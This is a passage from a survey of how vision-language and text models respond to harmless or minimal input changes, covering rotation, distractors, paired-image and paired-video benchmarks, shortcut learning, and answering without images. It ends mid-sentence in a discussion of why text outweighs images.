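### Rotated pictures and questions about relations

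In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested three closed models on relations between objects, such as who is holding what or which thing stands beside another. They used three benchmarks, first with the original pictures and then with them rotated 90 degrees clockwise. The cells give accuracy in percent before and after the rotation.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
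|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5 → 82.6 | 86.1 → 80.9 | 80.1 → 73.3 |
| Reefknot, yes or no | 76.6 → 73.0 | 75.4 → 71.7 | 72.3 → 65.2 |
| R-Bench, yes or no | 80.2 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 48.9 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| MMRel, yes or no | 89.8 → 58.8 | 90.9 → 53.3 | 64.0 → 30.5 |

The drops on MMRel are large but hard to interpret. If rotation merely confused a model, its score on balanced yes-or-no questions should fall towards 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 30.5%, possibly because rotation changed the correct answers to many questions about left and right. A strong lean towards "yes" or "no" could also explain the score if the question set was unbalanced.

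Shin and colleagues argue that people mentally turn the picture upright and give the same answer. That seems right for "Is the man riding the horse?" but doubtful for "Is the cup to the left of the lamp?", which doesn't specify whose left is meant. The R-Bench results are harder to explain by a change in the correct answer. All three models answered the same questions, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 27 points and GPT-5.1 lost fewer than two.

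GPT-5.1 answered Reefknot's questions about relations less accurately when the pictures were rotated, and telling it about the rotation made almost no difference. A small separate program detected the orientation correctly more than 99% of the time. When that program turned the pictures upright, GPT-5.1 scored within about half a point of its original accuracy.

A steady score can mislead. DeepSeek-Janus 7B, an older open model in the same study, scored 64.66% on R-Bench with the original pictures and exactly the same when they were turned clockwise or anticlockwise. Identical scores across thousands of questions suggest that the model made little use of the pictures.

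The researchers tested the effects of noise and blur only on GPT-5.1. On Reefknot's multiple-choice questions about what is visible, a fairly mild blur lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 62.2%. Accuracy on other groups of questions fell by about two to six points under the four corruptions tried. The paper also reports drops of 9 to 12 points on R-Bench, but these appear to be a mistake, because they match a starting accuracy of 89.8%, GPT-5.1's score on MMRel. Measured from the model's actual R-Bench score of 80.2%, the effect ranges from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.1.

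### Irrelevant text and pictures

A change can also add irrelevant material while leaving the original intact. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, built a set of 8,100 school science questions with distractions in the image or the text. In one example, the sentence "The Earth is actually flat" comes just before a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the distracting text, and the image generator Stable Diffusion made the pictures.

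Irrelevant text usually did more harm than irrelevant images. Adding a useless hint to questions that had no hint lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 7.0 points, InternVL2-2B's by 9.1 and GPT-4o's by 2.0. Adding an unrelated picture to text-only questions lowered their scores by 2.3, 4.6 and 0.5 points, respectively.

Training a model to reason at length before answering didn't reliably protect it from the added hints. VL-Rethinker and MM-EUREKA, two reasoning models with about seven billion parameters each, lost 5.8 and 6.7 points. A closed model lost only 0.4 points, but the paper calls it "GPT-o4 mini" in the text and "GPT-4o mini" in the results table. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model and GPT-4o mini is not, so this result doesn't show whether reasoning helps.

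However, inserting an irrelevant picture next to the original raised accuracy by 6.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by similar amounts for the two small reasoning models. An unrelated landscape shouldn't help answer a science question, so the insertion may have altered something else, such as how the models process the prompt. The losses in the same experiment could have a similar cause.

Liu and colleagues also tried defences. Telling the models to ignore distractions helped only a little, while further training on examples with distractions seemed to work better.

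### The same failures in text-only models

Language models showed this sensitivity even without images. By 2023, researchers had found that adding an irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem could lead a model to a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues (2024, cited in *Sci-Rho*, 2026) showed that reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change which one a model picks, even though the content stays the same.

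The best-known work on arithmetic is GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, which turns school word problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) counts GSM-Symbolic among several studies that exposed fragile reasoning by adding irrelevant quantities or altering superficial tokens. It also objects that changing the numbers tests whether a model has memorised the problem but alters the mathematics too. Renaming Anna to Maria in a problem about 5 apples leaves the solution the same, but giving her 17 apples changes the correct answer and may make the sum harder, so an error there isn't a failure under a meaning-preserving change.

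In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed only details that should not affect the answer. They took 677 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. In 341 they replaced the characters' names, and in the other 336 they rewrote numbers in an equivalent form, such as "60 percent" for "60%". They then counted the problems that a model solved in the original version but failed in the altered one.

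| Model | New names | Rewritten numbers | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are far higher than the 7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the picture changed, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Solving a word problem takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. The score also leaves out problems that went from wrong to right, so it overstates the net loss of accuracy. Part of the effect of rewriting the numbers could come from how a program extracts the final answer, if a model that reads "60 percent" also tends to write its own answer in words.

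The researchers then looked for the point inside each model where the answer went wrong. They ran the altered problem again and replaced some internal activations at one layer with those from the original problem. This restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B, and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Although the three models are similar in size and their failures looked similar on the surface, Llama's errors passed through a few layers where one replacement could correct them, while errors in the other two were spread more widely.

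All three models date from 2024 or earlier and answer without extended reasoning. The evidence on reasoning models is thinner. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) reports that small ones kept reasonable accuracy on restructured problems but explained their solutions differently. However, it measured consistency partly by how many words two explanations shared, and a person who solves the same problem correctly twice can also explain it in different words. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), OpenAI's o3 tried to solve a problem using numbers from irrelevant sentences. This was one conversation, so it shows that a strong reasoning model can make this mistake, but not how often this happens.

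A vision-language model contains a language model, and some of its sensitivity to wording may come from there. Text-only tests can't explain why a two-pixel shift in the image changes an answer, though, because the wording of the question stays the same.

### Does a larger or newer model flip less?

Wani and colleagues compared models of different sizes in three families and found that the larger ones were no steadier, even though larger models usually answer more questions correctly. The last column gives the share of SeedBench images on which at least one alteration changed the answer.

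| Model | Accuracy on original images | Images affected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

Overlaid instructions inflate these totals, and larger models may be better at reading them. But the instructions can't explain everything, because sideways shifts alone affected 23% of images for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Gemma-3-12B. On MMMU, a harder benchmark, the share of images affected across all types of change rose from 45% for Qwen3-VL-2B to between 61% and 71% for larger models in the same family.

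The 32B model was much less accurate than the 2B model, which Wani and his co-authors attribute to their scoring by option probabilities. They don't rely on the 32B result, but they scored every model this way, so the method may also have distorted the other models' flip rates, if less obviously.

LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B had the fewest affected images, but its accuracy was 33%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. It seems to have been stable largely because it tended to pick the same options whatever the image showed, so part of the apparent decline in robustness with size may arise because larger models rely more on the image.

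Results from other comparisons of model size are mixed. In the Bar-Ilan results, 52% of images were fragile for the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL and 36% for the 7B version. Added hints lowered InternVL2's score by 7.3 points at one billion parameters and 2.4 at 26 billion, and larger LLaVA models in the same study also lost less than smaller ones. But Qwen2-VL's loss grew from 6.4 points at two billion parameters to 7.7 at seven billion.

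Saxena and colleagues tested models on corrupted images and counted the settings under which a model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy. On MMBench, these made up 3.8% of the settings for both Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B, and 5.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The share was higher for InternVL3.5 at every size, from 8.3% to 9.8%, so model family mattered more than the number of parameters. The largest Qwen model still made the fewest errors on corrupted images overall, mainly because it started with higher accuracy and kept most of it.

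In these studies, larger models tend to be more accurate, but the effect of size on stability varies with the model family, the type of input change and the scoring method. The results therefore don't support the general claim that larger models are less robust.

There are few direct comparisons between model generations. On SeedBench, the Bar-Ilan group and Wani and colleagues used the same eight sideways shifts. The shifts affected 21% of images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 17% for Qwen3-VL-2B, a later and smaller model. The two groups scored answers differently, so the four-point gap is weak evidence of progress. The newer training recipe does not appear to have removed the problem.

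### Tests of 2026 models

There seems to be no test yet of how the strongest models of autumn 2026 handle harmless changes to images or questions. The closest is by Jung et al., who found that slight changes in exposure altered some answers from both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B on medical scans. The table gives the share of predictions that changed for each of two types of MRI scan.

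| Model | Images in reverse order | Question reworded | Answer labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22%, 28% | 14%, 13% | 12%, 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10%, 14% | 9%, 12% | 2%, 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 18%, 15% | 15%, 10% | 9%, 9% |

GPT-5.4, the newest of the three models, changed its predictions most often when the order of the images was reversed. The percentages imply only about 80 to 90 cases for each type of scan, so differences of a few points mean little. Some of the changes may also be run-to-run variation. Even so, a diagnosis that depends on the order of the images is a practical problem.

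*BRUCE* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on corrupted science images. It describes Claude Opus 4.7 as fairly competitive on chemistry questions from ScienceQA despite poor robustness. On a harder set of chemistry questions, GPT-4.1 had one of the best scores with clean images, at 21.7%. Because even the best models fail nearly four in five of these questions without corruption, their drop in accuracy is a poor measure of robustness.

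Repeated runs can reveal instability that a single accuracy score would miss. *Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap in Adversarial Defenses Against Vision-Language Model-Based Plagiarism* (2026) altered Karnaugh maps, which are grids that engineers use to simplify logical formulas, and put each question to the models several times. With altered maps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by majority vote rose from 90% to 100%, but its strict consistency across runs fell from 90% to 70%. Someone who looked only at the majority vote would conclude that the alteration had helped, even though any single answer had become more likely to conflict with the answer from another run.

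## Small changes that should alter the answer

Changing a picture can expose a model that ignores it only if the change makes a different answer correct. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) used two photographs of butterflies, one with open wings and one with closed wings, and asked of each, "Are the butterfly's wings closer to being open or closed?"

A model that answers from the question alone, or from something both photographs share, such as the presence of a butterfly, gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong. Scoring each question separately often fails to reveal this. Suppose a collection has 80 photographs of butterflies with open wings and 20 with closed wings. A model that always answers "open" gets 80% of the questions right, but if every photograph is given a partner with the opposite answer, the model never gets both questions in a pair right.

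Pairing doesn't remove every shortcut. If the open-winged butterflies all sit on flowers and the closed-winged ones on bark, a model can tell them apart by the background. Test builders have therefore tried several ways to keep everything else in the two inputs the same.

### Pairs of images

Each of the 400 items in Winoground, which Thrush and colleagues published in 2022, has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model rates how well each caption fits each picture. In the strictest version of the test, it passes an item only if both correct matches get higher ratings than both incorrect ones. A model that rated at random would pass about 17% of items, while people passed 85.5%.

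Each pair of captions in Winoground uses the same words in a different order, so a model that ignores word order must rate both captions the same and can't pass. Yamada, Tang and colleagues note in *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) that the models of the time, including CLIP, scored close to chance or below it. They also cite later work which found that Winoground requires more than attention to word order. Some items require sophisticated common sense, and others require spotting a small object in a low-resolution picture. A model could therefore fail one of those items even if it understood how the captions differ.

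Tong and colleagues searched for pairs of pictures to which the vision encoder CLIP gives almost the same vector (similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, gives clearly different ones (similarity below 0.6). People then looked for a visible difference between the pictures in each pair and wrote a question about it. This produced 150 pairs, including the butterflies. GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, compared with 95.7% for people and 25% for guessing. The pairs were chosen to be hard for CLIP, so the score probably understates how often GPT-4V would notice a difference between two ordinary photographs.

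NaturalBench also starts from pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP-type models mixed up. A language model wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs, and people checked the results. Humans scored above 90% on groups of two questions and two images, and the models of 2024, including GPT-4o, trailed them by 50 points or more.

Much of that gap comes from scoring that requires several answers to be right at once. In the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of single NaturalBench questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get $0.79^2$, or 62%, of pairs right and $0.79^4$, or 39%, of groups of four. A person who answered 98% of single questions correctly, also with independent errors, would get 92% of the groups right. A difference of 19 points on single questions becomes 53 points on groups.

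### Familiar things with one detail changed

For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues edited pictures of familiar subjects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a dog. They asked models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to count the stripes or legs. The models counted almost perfectly in the unedited pictures but got about 17% right in the edited ones.

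Such models would score about 58% on a test with equal numbers of ordinary and altered pictures, somewhat better than guessing between two options. But they could get both pictures right in no more than 17% of the pairs. The ordinary pictures are also poor tests of counting, because a model that recognises the logo can answer "three" without counting anything.

About three quarters of the wrong answers were the usual number for the subject, so most errors weren't random miscounts. When Vo and colleagues told the models to rely only on the image, or to check their answer, accuracy rose by only about two points, so the models weren't simply interpreting the question as one about the brand instead of the picture. They seem to have relied on prior knowledge of logos and dogs even when the picture contradicted it. That knowledge is itself some evidence that they had learned something about the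 world, but they failed to update it from the image.

Changing the colours of fruit and vegetables exposed a different fault in CLIP. Yamada and colleagues placed two kinds side by side, such as a lemon and an eggplant, and asked CLIP to choose the colour of one of them from five options. CLIP was almost perfect with a single object, but with two it did worse than guessing because it chose the other object's colour about 80% of the time, for example calling the lemon purple.

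The researchers then used an image generator to make fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant. With one object in the picture, CLIP still got about 80% right, so it could detect an unusual colour. With two, it chose almost at random between the two colours in the picture. It had apparently detected the colours and the objects, but not which colour belonged to which object. Yamada and colleagues suggest that with ordinary colours, the word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow, so "purple" is the best word for the rest of the picture.

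This fault doesn't necessarily carry over to a model that writes its answers. OFA, the one model in the study trained only to predict the next piece of an output, showed little or no sign of the bias. But two models that combined such training with CLIP-style matching still showed a good deal of it when they wrote captions. Today's vision-language models are mostly trained by next-word prediction but often start from a CLIP-type encoder, so they could show the bias or largely avoid it.

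### Pairs of videos

Two video clips can show the same person, room and objects and differ only in what happens, so they can be matched more closely than photographs. In *Vinoground* (2024), an early test of this kind, models matched 1,000 short clips with captions that described different orders of events or different changes to an object. GPT-4o, the best model, scored about 50% and people about 90%.

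Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*. Their benchmark, MVP, pairs each video with a visually similar one for which the same question has the opposite answer. It has about 55,000 questions, in about 27,400 pairs, and takes its videos from nine existing collections. Nearly half of the questions are about a robot handling objects. The others cover people handling objects, the order of events, and simple physics, including whether a filmed event is possible.

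People got 92.9% of the pairs right. The best open model got 40.2%, where guessing would get 25%. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, list MVP among the benchmarks for world models, so the score matters for the wider argument. But 40.2% is easy to misread as saying that the model understood two pairs in five. If a model answers each single question correctly 63% of the time and its errors are independent, its paired accuracy is

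$$0.63 \times 0.63 \approx 0.40$$

An accuracy of 63% on two-option questions isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Models that behave differently could get the same paired score of 40%. One could reliably answer 20% of the pairs and guess on the rest, because $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.40$. Another could reliably answer 40% of the pairs and give the same answer to both videos in the rest, which would give it 70% accuracy on single questions. Telling these cases apart requires the accuracy on single questions as well as the paired score.

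The human score also shows that the realistic maximum is below 100%. According to Meta's *Leaderboard*, software matched the videos, so some of the 7% of pairs that people missed may contain a wrong label or a difference too slight to see. The leaderboard ranks newer models on a smaller "mini" version of the benchmark, whose scores aren't directly comparable with the 40.2%.

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller test with more checking by hand. GPT-5 wrote descriptions of two videos that should differ in only one respect, together with two questions. The researchers then found suitable clips online, filmed people acting out the descriptions, or made the videos in a simulator. Two annotators reviewed each item separately and kept it only if both approved all of it. The test has 600 items, with videos averaging 8.5 seconds.

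In one description, a girl walks in a park and gradually speeds up. In its partner she gradually slows down. The correct answers are:

| | Does the girl gradually speed up? | Does the girl gradually slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| She speeds up | Yes | No |
| She slows down | No | Yes |

Suppose a model assumes that the girl speeds up in whichever video it receives, so it answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second for both videos. It gets both questions right for one video and both wrong for the other, so its accuracy on single questions is 50%. But its paired accuracy is zero, because it gets neither question right for both videos. Li and colleagues use a stricter main score that requires all four answers to be right, which guessing would achieve 6.3% of the time.

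Because every TimeBlind question has two options and the correct option changes between the videos, the published scores also show how often a model repeated its answer. A model gets exactly one video of a pair right only when it gives the same answer to both. If $a$ is its accuracy on single questions and $P$ its paired accuracy, then

$$\text{share of repeated answers} = 2(a - P)$$

provided that each reply was one of the two options. The table applies this to the results at one frame per second. All figures are percentages.

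| Model | Single questions right | Both videos right | Same answer to both | Both videos wrong | All four answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 60.2 | 32.0 | 7.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 58.5 | 37.6 | 3.9 | 46.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7 | 41.0 | 55.4 | 3.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9 | 38.1 | 57.6 | 4.3 | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 12.2 | 13.6 |
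| LLaVA-Video-7B | 57.8 | 18.1 | 79.4 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| People | 99.3 | 98.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 98.2 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

On TimeBlind, LLaVA-Video-7B does better than guessing on single questions but worse than guessing on pairs, because it gives the same answer to both videos nearly 80% of the time. When GPT-5 gave different answers to the two videos, both were correct in 94% of cases. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro was 89%, and guessing would give 50%. So the models usually fail by not responding to the change, and rarely by mistaking each video for the other.

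Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5 could have earned its score without following the events. It got all four answers right on 4.5% of items when given one random frame instead of the video, 3.0% when given the frames in random order, and 1.5% when given no video, all below the 6.3% expected from guessing. The shuffled version contains the same pictures as the original, so GPT-5's 46.3% on the original must depend on the order of the frames. This is good evidence that the model uses motion and sequence on many items, though it misses them on others.

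### Newer scores

In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Du, Liu and colleagues ran later models on TimeBlind in May 2026, using 32 frames from each video. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all four answers right on 45.5% of items and GPT-5.1 on 27.0%. Taken at face value, these scores are worse than those of the models' predecessors.

Differences in settings probably explain much of this. Li and colleagues had also tested GPT-5 with 32 frames, and it scored 48.3%. A real loss of 21 points from one version to the next seems unlikely, and a difference in how long the models reasoned before answering could produce a gap that large. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B also scored differently in the two studies, with 19.7% at one frame per second and 27.8% with 32 frames. These results show no progress on TimeBlind between late 2025 and spring 2026, but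 the settings differ too much to rule it out. The highest published score is still 56.2%, from Gemini 3 Pro at five frames per second.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on DyBench, which Du and colleagues built to test a method of training on pairs. DyBench has 1,507 pairs of videos, which they made by playing a video backwards, mirroring it, or joining two pieces of action in the opposite order. For example, a clip of someone opening a drawer shows someone closing it when played backwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 71.7% of the pairs right, Qwen3-VL-8B 50.4% and GPT-5.1 44.9%.

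The study reports accuracy on all the videos and on the original half, which together give the accuracy on the altered half. GPT-5.1 scored 76.7% on the original videos and about 51% on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 88.3% to about 76%, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 78.9% to about 58%. A model that attended equally to both halves should score about the same on each, since the question and the options are the same.

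One explanation is that the models favour whatever usually happens, as they did with the logos and the dogs. This bias would help with original footage, which shows usual events, and hurt when the video runs backwards. But reversed footage can also be harder to follow because it looks unnatural. Mirrored clips could help separate the two explanations, because things move left about as often as right.

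### What a low paired score leaves open

A low paired score shows that the model often failed to use the difference between two inputs. The model may not have received the difference, may have received it but failed to interpret it, or may have had the right information and still answered incorrectly. TimeBlind offers some evidence on each possibility.

At one frame per second, a model sees about eight frames of an average TimeBlind video. If someone shakes a cup several times a second, the cup could be in nearly the same place in every frame, and the video would look the same as one where the person holds it still. Li and colleagues varied the frame rate to see how much this mattered. The table gives the percentage of items with all four answers right.

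| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 frames per second | 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 49.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8 | 35.0 | 26.5 |

Raising the frame rate from one to five per second improved the scores of three of the four models by 5 to 9 points, so some of their failures at the lower rate came from missing frames. At ten frames per second, much or all of that gain disappeared, although the models had more information. Even at its best frame rate, Gemini 3 Pro failed on 44% of items, and missing frames are unlikely to explain all of those failures. The study lists the same human score, 98.2%, at every frame rate, which suggests that people took the test only once. If they watched ordinary smooth video, the comparison at one frame per second is unfair to the models.

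Accuracy also depended on how the two videos differed. GPT-5 got 58.3% of items right when the videos showed different actions or changes of state, but only 32.4% when they differed in how something happened, such as its speed, force or extent. Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 45.1% to 12.7%. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models lack a grasp of physical quantities. But speed and force are also hard to judge from a few still pictures, so the result could equally come from the models' input. The researchers concede that the line between a gentle push and a forceful one is partly subjective, although their annotators agreed well on such items.

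Longer reasoning adds no visual information, so its effect on scores gives some evidence about the last possibility. On a random 30% of the items, the version of Qwen3-VL-235B that reasons before answering scored 36.1%, compared with 25.6% for the standard version. GPT-5 gained 3.3 points, or six items out of 180. The standard Qwen model may therefore have had enough information in some cases and failed to use it. But the two Qwen versions were trained differently, and the reasoning version might also have learned to draw more from the frames.

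A more direct approach is to look for the information inside a model. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the internal activations of video encoders that had learned without captions or questions. They used 4,943 MVP pairs, each with one physically plausible video and one implausible one. With V-JEPA, an encoder from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video, a linear probe classified both videos correctly in 47.5% of the test pairs. A probe that could compare different moments of the video did so in 95.0%.

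The difference between the two videos was therefore present in V-JEPA's activations, but a simple classifier couldn't extract it reliably. A vision-language model with such an encoder could still fail if its language model never learned to make the comparison. The 95.0% isn't comparable to the 40.2% that the best open model scored on MVP, as Punzo and colleagues warn. Their probes were trained on 2,965 similar pairs, didn't have to read a question, and used encoders that process only video.

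## Shortcut learning as an explanation

When models counted the stripes on an altered Adidas logo, most of their wrong answers were "three", the number on the real logo. That answer would have been right for almost any Adidas logo in their training data. One explanation for brittleness is that models learn many such shortcuts, which give correct answers as long as new pictures resemble those in the training data.

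### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched shape, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

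Memorising is a different failure from shortcut learning. A network that had only memorised its training pictures would fail on any new picture, including a new star in one of the usual corners. Developers can catch memorising with an ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same collection as the training data, but they can't catch a shortcut that way because the cue works equally well in the training and test sets.

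Dataset bias is a property of the data, not the model. If most photographs of cows in a dataset also show grass, the dataset is biased, and a model could learn to detect grass instead of cows. Geirhos and colleagues call this a shortcut opportunity. A model that learned the shape of a cow from the same photographs would not rely on this shortcut.

The line between a shortcut and a legitimate rule of thumb is not always clear. People also use context, and recognise objects faster in familiar settings. Grass is reasonable evidence for a cow when the animal is a distant brown blur. It becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it even though the animal is in plain view, and so fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule depends on what people want from the model. When the question is how many stripes are in a picture, the intended rule is clearly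 to count them.

### Why training favours the easy cue

Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 photographs of shops, each with the question "Is the shop open?" Every door has a sign that reads OPEN or CLOSED, and the sign is always right. The windows are lit in 490 of the 500 open shops and dark in 490 of the 500 closed ones. A model that answers "yes" when the windows are lit and "no" when they are dark is right on 98% of the training photographs and about 98% of new ones from the same streets.

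At first the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for every photograph. With two possible answers, each training example pushes the score for "yes" up or down by an amount proportional to

$$y - p$$

where $p$ is the model's probability of "yes", and $y$ is 1 if the shop is open and 0 if it is closed. Every photograph therefore starts with a push of 0.5 in the right direction, and the model could reduce its errors by using either the light or the sign. But a bright window is a simple property that fills many patches, whereas reading a sign means combining small strokes into letters. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, tends to find simple functions first, so the model learns to use the light.

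Once it gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 for lit windows and 0.02 for dark ones, the push is only 0.02 for the 980 typical photographs. It is 0.98 for the 20 exceptions. The average push towards using the sign is now

$$0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.98 \approx 0.04$$

compared with 0.5 at the start. Longer training might still teach the model to read the sign, because the exceptions remain. Without exceptions, the push would shrink towards zero as the model grew more confident, and nothing in the data would favour the sign over the light.

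The model's rule produces both faults that perturbation tests are designed to detect. Each row starts from a photograph of an open shop with a lit window.

| Change | Correct answer | Model's answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lights go off | Yes | No | Oversensitive |
| The sign changes to CLOSED | No | Yes | Insensitive |

The model's answer changes with the light even when the shop stays open, and it doesn't change when only the sign does. So although the model scores 98% on the ordinary test, its paired accuracy is zero on pairs of photographs that differ only in the sign.

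A million more photographs from the same streets wouldn't help much, since the light would predict the answer just as well in those. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) makes the general point that more data usually makes shortcuts less sufficient, but not when the new data have the same bias. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes a similar problem in self-driving cars that learn by imitating people. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing, so a network can do well in training by repeating its previous action. Such a network keeps the car stopped when a red light turns green.

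### Answers without an image

The question is often the easiest cue for a vision-language model to use. The model has learned from text that bananas are yellow, so it can answer "What colour is the banana?" from its language prior, the answer it would favour without the image. Researchers can remove the image to measure how often such priors are enough to answer correctly.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Without the pictures or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest for medical ones.

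Lucky guesses inflate these percentages. On a test with four options, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them keeps a third of its accuracy. Some questions also include a written case history, and a doctor could often narrow down the answer from that alone. A correct answer without the image therefore doesn't always mean the model used a shortcut.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without any of the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and options must therefore contain patterns that predict the answers. Any model trained on similar data could have learned this shortcut, but the experiment does not show that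 GPT-5.1 or the other vision-language models used it. Mentioning a benchmark's name in the prompt did raise those models' accuracy, which suggests that they had learned something about the datasets themselves.

The models often gave no sign that the image was missing. When Asadi and colleagues asked models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, about nonexistent images in 20 subject areas, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such an invented image a mirage. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah and Haque, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models across ten kinds of question.

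GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess. They suggest that models answer more conservatively when told to guess. Whatever the reason, asking a model to guess will not identify every question it can answer without the image.

None of this shows what a model does when it has the image. If it answers "yellow" with and without a photograph of a banana, it may have ignored the photograph, or the photograph may have supported the answer it would have given anyway. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that the output alone can't distinguish these cases, and compares the two answers only as a proxy. On some tests, such as MMBench, the image clearly matters, because accuracy falls steeply without it.

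### When the text contradicts the image

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) separated the two sources by making them disagree. GPT-4o wrote a false description of each picture that would lead to a wrong answer, and the researchers put it in the prompt with a warning that the text might contain errors. The table gives the results on VQAv2, a benchmark of everyday photographs. The last column covers cases where the model gave different answers from the image alone and the text alone, and its answer when given both matched one of them. It shows the percentage of those cases in which the answer matched the text.

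| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with false text | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their results varied widely. LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy, while Claude Sonnet lost none. Sonnet was less robust on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, where it followed the false text in 29% of such cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

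Following a written description is sometimes reasonable, since a caption may come from someone who knows more than the picture shows. The models also tended to follow the text when they were confident in it and unsure about the image, and the image in the opposite case, as a sensible person would. But Phi-3.5-Vision followed the text more often when the text came before the image, which is harder to defend because the order is no evidence of which is correct.

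Deng and colleagues offer a partial theory of why text wins. Let $N$ be the number of text-only training examples and $M$ the number with images. Under certain assumptions, they derive an upper limit on the model's expected error for each kind of input. The limits contain the terms
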